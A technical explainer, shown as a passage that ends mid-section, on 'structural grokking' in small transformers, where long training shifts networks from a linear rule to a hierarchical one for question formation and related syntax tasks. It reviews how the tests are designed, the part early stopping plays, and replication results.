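# Structural grokking in transformers: how long training can produce hierarchical generalisation, and how depth affects it

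## What is structural grokking?

Structural grokking is a pattern in how some neural networks learn grammar. Early in training, the network settles on a rule based on the order of words, which gives the right answer on every kind of sentence seen in training. After a long stretch in which nothing seems to improve, it switches to a rule based on how words group into phrases. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) named the pattern and reported it in small versions of the transformer, the type of network that underlies today's chatbots.

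### Two rules for one question

In the usual test, a network has to turn a statement into a yes/no question. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, illustrate the problem with statements about a walrus, two of which are enough to define most of the terms:

- My walrus does move the dogs that do wait.
- My walrus who doesn't sing does move.

(An ordinary speaker would say "my walrus moves the dogs". The designers of the test put an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "don't", into every clause, so that making a question always comes down to moving one auxiliary to the front.)

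The statement about the dogs contains two auxiliaries, "does" and "do", and the correct question is "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two different rules produce this question. The **hierarchical rule** moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Applying it requires recognising that "that do wait" is a relative clause modifying "dogs", and that the main clause is the part about the walrus moving them. The **linear rule** moves the first auxiliary to the front, which requires no grammar beyond recognising an auxiliary.

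The two rules give different questions for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." The relative clause sits between "walrus" and its verb, so the first auxiliary, "doesn't", belongs to the relative clause and not the main clause. The hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", which is not English.

Subject-verb agreement shows the same contrast. In "my zebra by the yaks swims", the verb is singular because its subject, "zebra", is singular. A linear rule that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "swim". In general, hierarchical rules pick out a word by its place in the sentence's phrase structure, while linear rules use its position in the string.

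Suppose that every question in a network's training data comes from a statement like the one about the dogs. Both rules fit every example, so researchers call the training data **ambiguous**. (Statements with a relative clause inside the subject do occur in the training data, but only as sentences for the network to copy.) To find out what the network has learned, researchers measure both its **in-domain accuracy**, which is accuracy on new examples of the same sentence types as the training data, and its **generalisation accuracy**, which is accuracy on structurally novel examples, such as questions about the walrus who doesn't sing, where only the hierarchical rule gives the right answer. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) point out in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that a network that always follows the linear rule and one that always follows the hierarchical rule both score 100% in-domain,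 but on the novel questions the first scores 0% and the second 100%. In-domain accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two networks, however many sentences researchers test.

### What the network does

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens. In large commercial models these are often fragments of words, but Qin and colleagues use a vocabulary of 72 tokens, each a whole word or symbol. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's list from a weighted average of the lists at that position and earlier ones. Attention heads set the weights. Each layer has several heads (four in the networks of Murty and colleagues), so one can draw mostly on the previous word while another draws on the subject of the sentence. The number of layers is the network's **depth**.

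From the last layer comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as a guess at which one comes next, and training consists of improving these guesses. For the statement about the dogs, the full training sequence has 21 tokens: the statement, a marker that calls for a question, and the question itself. Writing the tokens as $s_1, \dots, s_{21}$, training tries to make

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

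as small as possible, that is, to give each token a high probability given the ones before it. Token 12 is the fronted auxiliary. So although the network never states a rule, its choice of rule is easy to read off: give it a statement and the marker, and look at which auxiliary it predicts next.

The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, change a little at each training step, and these runs last for hundreds of thousands of steps. The weights start at random values, and the examples come in random order. A **seed** is the number that fixes both. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained an older type of network on the question task, changing only the seed from run to run, and for one design the generalisation accuracy ranged from 17% to 90%. Because a single run is such weak evidence, the later experiments report how many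 seeds out of ten or fifty succeeded.

### Classic grokking

The name comes from an earlier discovery about networks trained on arithmetic. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer to fill in the tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps around at 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn about a number only from the equations containing it.

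The network trained on half of the equations and was tested on the other half. It fitted the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and its accuracy caught up only near step 1,000,000. This late rise from chance towards perfect accuracy was named "grokking", after a slang word for understanding something thoroughly.

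Power and colleagues deliberately made that run an extreme case, to show how late the change can come. They left out weight decay, a common technique that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives they tried. The amount of training data also affects the delay. When the network trained on 25–30% of a table of permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the delay mostly disappeared, and accuracy on the training and held-out data rose more or less together. On some operations, the network never generalised within the training budget, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

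Grokking can also occur outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Researchers still disagree about why the delay happens. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (Hidajat, Stoll and An, 2026) lists shrinking weights, the emergence of useful features and the late discovery of sparse subnetworks among the existing explanations.

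### How structural grokking differs

Both phenomena involve a long wait and then an improvement on examples outside the training set. But the network's condition during the wait is very different:

| | Training examples | Held-out examples of the same kind | Structurally novel examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic grokking, before | near perfect | poor | none in the test |
| Classic grokking, after | near perfect | near perfect | none in the test |
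| Structural grokking, before | perfect | perfect | low |
| Structural grokking, after | perfect | perfect | high |

During the wait in classic grokking, the network has in effect memorised a list of equations and can't solve the rest. In structural grokking, the network already handles new sentences of familiar types during the wait, so it has a working rule, which it later replaces with another.

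In the conclusion of their 2023 paper, Murty and colleagues describe structural grokking as a shift "from memorization" to generalisation, which is a little misleading. They define memorisation as high in-domain accuracy with poor accuracy elsewhere, but a network that had only stored its training sentences would also fail on new in-domain ones. Qin and colleagues make a more careful distinction that fits the accuracies better. They describe classic grokking as a transition from memorisation to generalisation, and structural grokking as a transition from the linear rule to the hierarchical one.

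This picture is still idealised. Qin and colleagues found that in many runs generalisation accuracy swings up and down while in-domain accuracy stays at 100%, so training does not always produce a single clean switch. They also found that networks can reach perfect in-domain accuracy through a kind of memorisation. When the training sentences had only a handful of grammatical shapes, networks applied the hierarchical rule to those shapes but failed to extend it to others. These networks had memorised sentence patterns rather than individual sentences.

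During the wait in classic grokking, low held-out accuracy shows that the network has not yet generalised. In structural grokking, held-out accuracy is already perfect during the wait, so researchers would normally stop training. Murty and colleagues blame this habit for earlier reports that transformers fail the test.

They found that transformers trained on ambiguous data often do learn the hierarchical rule, long after in-domain accuracy has stopped improving. On two tasks with English sentences, networks of intermediate depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones seldom or never did. The networks at the best depth also had the most tree-like internal computation.

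All of this concerns small networks and sentences from artificial grammars. However, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) have since reported delayed generalisation on five grammatical phenomena during ordinary language-model training, in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*.

### Why linguists cared

The walrus questions come from a much older argument about how children learn grammar. Noam Chomsky held that children almost never hear the questions that would distinguish the two rules, yet they all end up with the hierarchical one. He concluded that people are born with a bias towards rules based on phrase structure. Linguists call this the argument from the **poverty of the stimulus**.

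*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets out that argument in steps. A learner has to find the correct rule $h_0$ among a set of candidates $H = \{h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n\}$. The sentences the learner hears are finite, noisy and sometimes misleading or ambiguous, so they rule out too few candidates. Learners still reliably arrive at $h_0$. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learning procedure could do this, so the argument's conclusion is that learners must have biases specific to language.

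It is hard to deny that learners need *some* bias. As McCoy and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper, any finite set of examples fits more than one generalisation. A child who learns that a blue triangle is a "blick" could take the word to mean "triangle" or "blue thing", and which one the child picks depends on the child. The dispute is about whether the bias has to be innate and about syntax.

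Researchers also disagree about how rare the decisive sentences are and when children master the hierarchical rule. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences addressed to children could show them which rule is correct, and count 0.22% in their own corpus of speech and simple written text. Critics have replied that children probably do hear some such questions, and it is not clear how many would be enough. *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (Crain and Nakayama, 1987) describes the classic experiment, which used yes/no questions to test whether children's rules depend on structure. Yang and colleagues take it to show that children apply the hierarchical rule consistently from about four years and seven months, but in later experiments children still made many mistakes on such questions at six and seven.

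Other critics accept the facts but look for a weaker bias that would explain them. *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) reviews several proposals. One is that a learner with both kinds of grammar available will choose the hierarchical one without a prior commitment to it. Another is that the structure of questions comes from the structure of their meanings, so syntax needs no constraint of its own.

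Researchers can test this kind of proposal with neural networks because they can decide what to build in. If a network with no built-in grammar learns the hierarchical rule from ambiguous data, then a learner can do so without an innate constraint on syntax. Early results gave little support for this. In the 2018 experiments, McCoy and colleagues tried six designs of recurrent network (an older type that processes a sentence one word at a time), and only one strongly preferred the main auxiliary. In experiments two years later that added a second grammatical task, the only networks that chose the hierarchical rule on both tasks were those built around each sentence's correct phrase structure, which combined words into phrases, and phrases into larger ones, instead of working through the sentence in order. Networks that worked word by word failed even when the input explicitly marked the phrases.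 Structural grokking was surprising after these results because the transformers had no such help and were simply trained for longer.

It is unclear how much this bears on how children learn. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, observe that one can always contrive a learning algorithm that prefers either rule, whatever the data, so finding a learner that gets it right proves little. They are more interested in whether a reasonably simple learner, with few assumptions about the task, can do so and still perform well on natural language. The evidence so far is weak for text of the kind and quantity that children meet. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 10 to 100 million words of child-oriented text, and the models picked the correct question over the incorrect one only 52–56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However,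 they stopped each run once it ceased to improve on held-out text, so a late change of rule would have had little chance to appear.

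## How can a test tell whether a model has learned a hierarchical rule?

Both rules give the same in-domain accuracy, so the test depends on the structurally novel examples and how they differ from the training data. Murty and colleagues used three tasks. Two of them, question formation and tense inflection, are English datasets from the 2020 paper by McCoy and colleagues. The third is bracket matching.

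| Task | Training examples | In-domain examples | Generalisation examples | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | first word of the question |
| Tense inflection | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | form of the main verb |
| Bracket matching | 200,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | type of the closing bracket |

### Question formation

A small artificial grammar generates the sentences. The version McCoy and colleagues published in 2018 has 26 noun forms (nearly all of them animals), 18 verbs and four auxiliaries. A noun in the main clause can have at most one modifier, either a prepositional phrase such as "by the zebra" or a relative clause such as "who does fly". Even this grammar allows more than $10^{15}$ sentences, so a network trains on only a tiny fraction of them.

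Each training example consists of a statement, a marker for one of two jobs, and the result. The network either turns the statement into a question or repeats it. Which combinations appear in training depends on where the relative clause is:

| Statement | Repeat it | Turn it into a question |
|---|---|---|
| No relative clause: "the newts do see my yak by the zebra" | training | training |
| Relative clause on the object: "the newts do see my yak who does fly" | training | training |
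| Relative clause on the subject: "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" | training | generalisation test only |

In the top two rows, the first auxiliary is always the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules give the same question. The subject in these examples can have a prepositional phrase, because a prepositional phrase contains no auxiliary. The statement in the bottom row is **centre-embedded**, meaning that a relative clause interrupts the main clause, here between "newts" and "do see". A question made from it would show which rule is correct, so centre-embedded sentences can appear in training only as sentences to repeat.

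These **copying examples** make up half of the training data. McCoy and colleagues included them in 2018 to make the test fair. Without any relative clauses on subjects, the training data would be consistent with English not allowing them, so a network's failure on such a sentence would reveal little about its rule for questions. In the 2018 data, which had a slightly different mix of the two jobs, about 40% of the copying examples had a relative clause on the subject. The network is therefore trained on sentences of the kind used in the generalisation examples, but not on turning them into questions.

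The training data are ambiguous about how to form questions, but the copying examples provide some evidence about phrase structure. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks", the plural "do" agrees with "walruses", although "newt" is nearer. A network can predict the words of such sentences better if it tracks which noun goes with which verb. Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers did much worse on the novel questions when trained without the copying examples.

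McCoy and colleagues also filtered the generalisation examples. They excluded statements in which the relative clause and the main clause have the same auxiliary, because both rules would then begin the question with the same word. They also excluded those in which one auxiliary is singular and the other plural, because a network could then find the right one by checking which agrees with the subject. Since the only auxiliaries are "do", "don't", "does" and "doesn't", the two auxiliaries in every remaining example are a word and its negation. Counting words wouldn't identify the main auxiliary either, because its position varies from sentence to sentence.

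### What the score on questions means

McCoy and colleagues scored their recurrent networks by **first-word accuracy**, which checks only the fronted auxiliary of each question. They didn't require every word to match because the networks rarely produced the exact question that either rule predicts. The networks cut sentences short or confused similar words, and in the 2018 experiments even the best design got only about 13% of the novel questions exactly right. Murty and colleagues also used first-word accuracy for transformers.

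First-word accuracy tests only half of the rule. To form a question, a network has to put an auxiliary at the front and delete it from its old position. In 2018, the recurrent design that was best at fronting the right auxiliary often deleted the wrong one. Given "his newt who can giggle could swim", it might produce "could his newt who giggle could swim". Such errors made up 24% of its output, while only 3% had the right auxiliary both fronted and deleted. Crain and Nakayama never observed this error in children, and the hierarchical rule doesn't predict it, but first-word accuracy counts it as a success. Transformers may well be better at the rest of the sentence. Still, high first-word accuracy is evidence only about which auxiliary the network chooses, not about whether it can form questions.

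A score of 0% on the novel questions is as informative as a score of 100%, because a network with no rule would sometimes be right by accident. Most networks in the 2020 experiments began over 98% of the novel questions with either the main auxiliary or the first one, so when they didn't front the main auxiliary, they were almost always following the linear rule.

A network that picked one of the four auxiliaries at random would be right about 25% of the time, and Qin and colleagues treat scores near 25% as a sign that a network is following neither rule. Such a score doesn't show that the network has partly learned the hierarchical rule.

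Scores around 50% are harder to interpret. A network that correctly identified whether the subject was singular or plural, but picked at random between "do" and "don't", would get about half of the questions right. A network that applied the hierarchical rule to half of the sentence types and the linear rule to the rest would also score about 50%. If the 50% is an average over ten seeds, it could also come from five perfect runs and five complete failures. Distinguishing these cases requires the results for individual seeds and sentence types.

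### Tense inflection

A network that fronts the right auxiliary may not have a general preference for hierarchical rules. It might instead be relying on some quirk of the question data, such as common short runs of words. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a second task in 2020. They expected such quirks to differ between tasks, so a network that followed the hierarchical rule on both would be stronger evidence of a general preference. One recurrent design did well on only one of the tasks, with a median score of 78% on novel questions but 0% on the novel examples of the second task.

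In **tense inflection**, the network changes a sentence from the past tense to the present. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) gives the example "My newt near the elephants ran". English uses "ran" for both singular and plural subjects, so the network must identify the subject to choose the right present-tense form. The hierarchical rule gives "runs", to agree with "newt", and the linear rule gives "run", to agree with "elephants", the most recent noun.

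McCoy and colleagues kept the training data ambiguous by making the nouns in each present-tense training example either all singular or all plural. In the generalisation examples, the nouns differ in number, so the two rules give different verb forms. Matching the nouns in number during training allows centre-embedded sentences in the tense task as well as in the copying examples, where the network repeats a past-tense sentence. Qin and colleagues give the training example "your unicorns that our xylophones comforted swam", where the main verb becomes "swim" under either rule because both nouns are plural.

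*Transformers Generalize Linearly* used a different version of the task, in which the training data are ambiguous because subjects in the present-tense examples have no modifiers. During training, the network never has to inflect a verb that is separated from its subject by another noun, so the generalisation examples are further from the training data than in the original version. Failure is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for the linear rule.

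The measure for this task is **main-verb accuracy**, the share of generalisation examples in which the main verb has the right form. In the 2020 experiments, the networks picked the right verb at least 87% of the time, and most of their errors were in whether it was singular or plural. Guessing between the two forms gives about 50% accuracy, so the 25% benchmark for questions doesn't apply.

A score near 0% on either task shows which rule the network prefers when the data allow both, but not whether it could learn the other. McCoy and colleagues checked this for one recurrent design by training it on versions of each task whose data fitted only one rule. It reached 100% first-word accuracy on both versions of the question task and 91% main-verb accuracy on both versions of the tense task. With ambiguous data, the same design had scored 1% and 4%.

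### German questions and passives

Two further tasks use the same design. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) includes German questions, such as one formed from "Die Hunde, die deine Löwen bewundern können, haben gewartet" ("The dogs that can admire your lions have waited"). The hierarchical rule moves "haben" to the front, while the linear rule moves "können". German expresses negation with a separate word, "nicht", so the choice is between different auxiliaries rather than between an auxiliary and its negated form.

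In passivisation, the network must turn "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail" into "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns". The linear rule moves the second noun to the front, which gives "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses". The linear and hierarchical rules give the same output throughout the training data because the subjects in the active-to-passive examples have no prepositional phrases, so the second noun is always the object. Ahuja and colleagues used both tasks alongside the two English ones, and scored the passives by whether the right noun had moved to the front.

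### Other rules that pass the tests

A perfect score on one of these tasks rules out the linear rule its designers had in mind, but not every other rule that ignores phrase structure. Ahuja and colleagues found one such rule that passes the tense test. In the tense dataset, the first noun in the sentence is always the subject of the main verb, so a network could score 100% on both the in-domain and the generalisation examples just by making the main verb agree with the first noun.

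They suspected that some of their own networks had done this. Transformers trained only to produce the output sentence scored well on tense inflection, but their internal computation did not look tree-like.

A more direct test for the shortcut is to look at the other verbs in the sentence. Ahuja and colleagues did this on a simpler task of their own, called **simple agreement**, which has no past-tense input. The network trains on 50,000 present-tense sentences. In the basic test, it receives the start of a sentence, such as "my zebra by the yaks", and is correct if it gives "swims" a higher probability than "swim". The network can pass this test too by making the verb agree with the first noun.

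The stricter **all-verb accuracy** counts a sentence as correct only if the network chooses the right form for every verb. In "my zebras that the yak admires swim", a network that makes every verb agree with "zebras" gets "swim" right but wrongly chooses "admire" instead of "admires". This first-noun strategy scores 33% on all-verb accuracy. Transformers trained to predict every word did substantially better, so they can't have been relying on that strategy alone. The evidence is good for simple agreement but less direct for tense inflection, where most of the results include only main-verb accuracy.

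The other tasks have shortcuts as well. In the passivisation data, every sentence has a single verb, and the object is always the first noun after it. A network could pass by moving that noun to the front. For questions, a slightly more complicated rule works:

- If "who" or "that" comes before the first auxiliary, front the second auxiliary.
- Otherwise, front the first auxiliary.

This rule succeeds because a relative clause in the question data always contains exactly one auxiliary. It would fail on sentences such as "the newt who does see the yak that does fly doesn't swim", where one relative clause is nested inside another and the main auxiliary, "doesn't", comes third. But the grammar never produces such sentences, so no score on this dataset could distinguish the shortcut from the hierarchical rule. Although the shortcut is contrived, the training questions give a network no reason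 to prefer either rule.

### Bracket matching

The bracket task involves much deeper nesting. A string of brackets is well nested if every bracket closes with a partner of the same type and pairs never cross: `([]{})` is well nested and `([)]` is not. Mathematicians call the set of all well-nested strings a **Dyck language**. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) defines a version with a limit on depth. Count the brackets that are still open after the first $t$ symbols of a string $w$:

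$$d(w_{1:t}) = \text{number of opening brackets} - \text{number of closing brackets}$$

The language Dyck-$(k,m)$ contains the well-nested strings with $k$ types of bracket whose nesting depth $d(w_{1:t})$ never exceeds $m$. Murty and colleagues used 20 types and a maximum depth of 10.

The network learns to predict the next bracket. It can't reliably predict the type of an opening bracket, but the preceding brackets fully determine the type of a closing one. After `([{}`, for instance, only the square bracket can close next. To predict every closing bracket correctly, the network needs to keep track of up to ten open brackets in order.

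Murty and colleagues defined the structure of a string by writing 1 for every opening bracket and 0 for every closing one, whatever its type. So `([{}])` has the structure 111000, and `([]{})` has the structure 110100. A generalisation string is one whose structure differs from that of all 200,000 training strings, so changing the bracket types in a training string doesn't produce one.

The new structures are probably longer than average. Three pairs of brackets can form only five structures, all likely to occur in training, but ten pairs can form 16,796. The test may therefore involve some generalisation to longer strings as well as to new structures.

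Murty and colleagues checked whether the model gave the correct closing bracket a higher probability than the other 19, so guessing would give 5% accuracy. They tested only closing brackets at least ten tokens after their opening brackets, which excludes easy cases such as a bracket that closes immediately after it opens.

A low score on this task is harder to interpret than a low score on questions. For questions, the linear rule fits all the training data and predicts a particular wrong answer. For brackets, the most obvious linear rule is to match the latest opening bracket in the string, but this fails on training strings. After `([]`, it would predict another `]`, when only the round bracket is still open. A network that does well on familiar structures and badly on new ones must have learned something else, perhaps a collection of patterns for common structures, but we can't tell what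 from the score alone.

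## Do transformers learn the hierarchical rule if they are trained long enough?

Before 2023, researchers who trained transformers from scratch on ambiguous data reported that the networks learned the linear rule. Murty and colleagues found that transformers could learn the hierarchical rule, and attributed the difference to longer training. Two other teams have since reproduced this improvement late in training, but some networks never learn the hierarchical rule, and others learn it and then lose it.

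### The earlier failures

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* tested encoder–decoder transformers, in which one stack of layers reads the statement and another writes the question. The networks were three layers deep and represented each token with 128 numbers. They were more accurate than all the recurrent networks on familiar sentence types, but their median first-word accuracy on the novel questions was 0.03% over ten seeds, with little variation between seeds. Every recurrent design had a higher median on the novel questions, and one had a median of 32.9%.

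They also failed on tasks other than questions and tense. In one, the transformers had to negate a sentence. They learned from sentences such as "The bird will sing because the cat will swim", where the main verb is also the first verb, so "not" goes before "sing" under either rule. When the "because" clause came first, as in "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", they nearly always negated "swim" instead. In another, they had to translate sentences into logical formulas. Given "The boy by the king sees himself", they usually took "himself" to mean the king.

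*Coloring the Blank Slate* used a single layer in the transformers it trained from scratch, because one-layer networks reproduced familiar outputs more accurately than two-layer ones. On average over ten runs, they fronted the right auxiliary in 7% of the novel English questions and 5% of the German ones. On passives, they moved the right noun in 4% of the English sentences and 7% of the German ones. Nearly all the other outputs followed the linear rule.

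Both papers concluded that the transformer architecture has no bias towards hierarchical rules. On this view, large language models handle syntax well because they were trained on so much text.

### Training past the plateau

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* allowed up to 100 passes through the training data, but used **early stopping**, which means checking the network on held-out examples at intervals and ending the run once the score stops improving. This saves computing time and keeps the network from fitting accidental features of its training examples. But here the held-out examples were as ambiguous as the training data, so early stopping could easily end a run before the network changed rules.

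Murty and colleagues let training continue, with runs of 300,000 steps on the two English tasks and 400,000 on bracket matching, using ten random seeds. Their models were decoder-only transformers, in which a single stack of layers takes in the statement as input and then generates the question. The models represented each token as a list of 512 numbers and had four attention heads per layer. Training used AdamW, a standard optimiser with weight decay, at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and with eight examples per step.

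They then compared generalisation accuracy at the point where early stopping would have ended training with accuracy at the end of the full run. At the depth that worked best for each task, average accuracy rose from under 40% to just under 90% on question formation, and from under 50% to just under 80% on tense inflection. Accuracy on new bracket structures also improved after in-domain accuracy had levelled off, although Murty and colleagues show the size of that improvement only in a graph.

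The network's design, the training data and the objective are the same at both points in training, so the improvement must come from the extra training. This is good evidence that these networks can learn more than early stopping suggests.

It is weaker evidence about what the networks were doing beforehand. If every network had been strictly following the linear rule when early stopping would have ended the run, the average would have been 0%. Averages near 40% or 50% would mean some networks had not fully adopted the linear rule by then, or had already begun to abandon it. To tell which, we need to look at individual runs.

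### How long is the wait?

The number of steps makes the wait sound longer than it is. With eight examples per step and 100,000 training examples, the number of passes through the data is

$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 8}{100{,}000} = 24.$$

For bracket matching, 400,000 steps and 200,000 training strings give 16 passes. Neither number is unusual for a small network and a small dataset.

In the experiments of Murty and colleagues, the training loss levels off unusually early. It is flat by about step 10,000, when the network has processed 80,000 examples, less than one pass through the data. It hardly falls any further in the remaining 97% of the run.

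(A flat loss is not a loss of zero. The network also has to predict the words of the statement, which the grammar picks at random. It can learn that a noun comes next, but not whether the noun will be "newt" or "yak".)

During the first pass, almost every example is new to the network, so it can't have reached its low loss by memorising individual examples. The early plateau is further evidence that the network already has a working rule, even if it is the wrong one.

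The improvement can also begin soon after the plateau. When Ahuja and colleagues repeated the question task, their networks had a generalisation accuracy of about 5% around step 9,000. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's weights) from step 15,000, about 1.2 passes through the data, scored 30%. The hierarchical rule thus starts to influence the output quite early but takes much longer to dominate it.

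The difficulty of the hierarchical rule doesn't seem to explain the wait. Ahuja and colleagues also trained transformers on the usual 100,000 examples plus 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule. Generalisation accuracy became perfect within a few thousand steps and stayed there. So the same kind of network can learn the rule quickly when the linear rule fails on part of the training data. With only ambiguous data, the network can also use the linear rule, which works equally well on every training example.

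### Does early stopping explain the earlier failures?

Early stopping may be part of the explanation, but the experiment of Murty and colleagues differed from the earlier ones in several other ways:

| | *Transformers Generalize Linearly* | *Coloring the Blank Slate* | Murty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of transformer | encoder–decoder | encoder–decoder | decoder-only |
| Layers, question task | 3 | 1 | 6 |
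| Runs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Passes through the data | up to 100, with early stopping | 15–20 to reach a high in-domain score | 24 |
| First-word accuracy on novel questions | 0.03% (median) | 7% (mean) | just under 90% (mean) |

The number of passes alone can't explain the difference. The one-layer networks needed 15–20 passes just to do well on familiar sentences, which is most of the training the 2023 networks received in total. If early stopping is the cause, the difference must depend on how long training continues after the plateau. *Coloring the Blank Slate* doesn't give a stopping rule for its one-layer networks, so it is hard to know how long they trained beyond it.

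Another experiment in *Coloring the Blank Slate* is harder to reconcile with the early-stopping argument. The paper also tested four 12-layer transformers that had already been trained on large collections of text, and these fronted the right auxiliary in 59–99% of the novel English questions. To test whether depth alone was responsible, the researchers replaced the learned weights with random ones and trained the networks on the ambiguous data for up to 500 passes, about twenty times as many as in the 2023 experiment.

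These networks did not learn the hierarchical rule. Their highest scores on English questions at any point in training were between 40% and 50%, and they produced almost no complete questions correctly. A network can score about 50% by getting only the auxiliary's number right, so even these peak scores are weak evidence of hierarchical generalisation. The networks didn't consistently follow the linear rule either. *Coloring the Blank Slate* suggests that they had too many parameters for such a small dataset and would have needed far more examples to learn a stable rule.

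Long training does not always produce the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues propose that the results conflict because earlier networks were trained to predict only the output sentence, while those of Murty and colleagues also had to predict the input. This is compatible with the explanation that earlier studies stopped training too soon. Stopping early would miss any late change to the hierarchical rule, but a network trained to predict only the output might never make that change.

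### Replications

Ahuja and colleagues followed the 2023 experiment closely, using the same datasets for the two English tasks and the same depths (six layers for questions and four for tense), learning rate and number of passes through the data (24). Their networks had eight attention heads per layer instead of four, with 18 million parameters for questions and 12 million for tense. They ran each experiment with five seeds.

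On both English tasks, generalisation accuracy averaged about 75%, though some seeds reached 100%. As in the original experiment, in-domain accuracy typically reached 100% long before generalisation accuracy became high. The same delay appeared on German questions, passives and simple agreement.

Their averages are lower than the original ones on questions, and the gap widens when the networks are more alike. With four heads per layer, as in the 2023 experiment, the average on questions was about 60%, compared with just under 90% for Murty and colleagues. This may well be chance. Suppose that every run ends at either 0% or 100% and that 80% of runs succeed. The average of $n$ runs then has a standard deviation of

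$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}},$$

which is about 18 percentage points for five runs and 13 for ten. With such small samples, the experiments agree that success is common, but they can't show exactly how common.

Real runs don't all end at 0% or 100%, however. With eight heads, the five runs averaged 76% on questions. If each had ended at 0% or 100%, the average would have been a multiple of 20%.

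Qin and colleagues trained a larger sample of six-layer networks on the original question data for 300,000 steps (they report 30 seeds in one place and 50 in another). Generalisation again improved long after the training loss and in-domain accuracy had levelled off, so the delay is not specific to one team's code or a few lucky seeds.

However, the replications are narrow. Both teams took most of their settings from the 2023 experiment and used sentences from the same small grammars. Neither team repeated the bracket task or tried the negation or reflexive tasks that transformers had failed in 2021.

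### What individual runs look like

Qin and colleagues' results also show that all the runs look much alike until the training loss converges. Generalisation accuracy then falls to 0% in every run.

This fall to the score that the linear rule predicts is strong evidence for the first stage of structural grokking, because it shows that the networks in these runs followed that rule consistently, at least for a while. The average of under 40% at early stopping was not enough to establish this.

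After the fall, the networks begin to get some novel questions right, but in many runs their accuracy on these questions swings widely instead of rising steadily to 100%. Its path also varies greatly between seeds, while the training loss and in-domain accuracy remain smooth and nearly identical. Qin and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily over each run, which makes the later changes to the weights smaller, but in some runs the accuracy kept swinging throughout training.

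To measure the swings, they saved each network every 2,000 steps and calculated how much its generalisation accuracy changed, on average, from one checkpoint to the next:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} |\mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}|$$

Here $T$ is the set of checkpoints, $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ is the generalisation accuracy at checkpoint $t$, and TV stands for total variation. A run of 300,000 steps has about 150 checkpoints. If a network's accuracy jumped once from 0% to 100%, its total variation would be 1/150, or about 0.007. If its accuracy alternated between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint, its total variation would be 0.6.

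Averaging over seeds hides this difference. If ten networks each switched cleanly from one rule to the other, but at different times, their average would climb gradually even though no single network improved gradually. The average could look much the same if a few networks switched early and kept the hierarchical rule while the rest swung back and forth, spending more and more of their time near 100%. A rising average therefore shows that the hierarchical rule becomes more common as training continues, but not that each network eventually settles on it.

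Final scores have a similar problem. If a network's accuracy is still swinging at step 300,000, its final score depends partly on when the run ended. A network that scored 60% could have scored 100% a few thousand steps earlier. Some networks that seem to have failed may have followed the hierarchical rule for part of the run, and some that seem to have succeeded might have stopped following it with more training.

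The swings also appeared in a network that wasn't trained from scratch. mBART, one of the 12-layer networks in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, is a multilingual model that had already learned from large amounts of text before it was trained on the question task. Its accuracy on the novel English questions started high and then varied dramatically, averaging 59% and peaking above 90%.

Qin and colleagues trace the instability to the mixture of sentence types in the training data. It is unknown whether longer training would remove it, because none of the three teams trained on the English tasks for more than 300,000 steps.

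Training past the plateau makes it hard to choose a checkpoint that follows the hierarchical rule. Early stopping gives a clear signal for when to end a run. After the plateau, however, in-domain accuracy stays the same while accuracy on the novel questions rises and falls, so in-domain accuracy can't be used to choose a checkpoint. Accuracy on the novel questions could be used instead, but that would rely on the evidence that the training data were designed to leave out.

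## Do the training objective and the architecture matter?

The transformers that failed the tests in 2021 and 2022 were trained to predict only the output sentence, while Murty and colleagues trained theirs to predict the input as well. Ahuja and colleagues believe that earlier papers overlooked this difference, and they tested whether it explains the conflicting results.

### Five training objectives

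A **training objective** determines which of a network's predictions count towards its loss. In the sequence for "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the statement takes up tokens 1 to 10 (including the full stop), the marker that calls for a question is token 11, and the question takes up tokens 12 to 21. The loss for the whole sequence has two parts:

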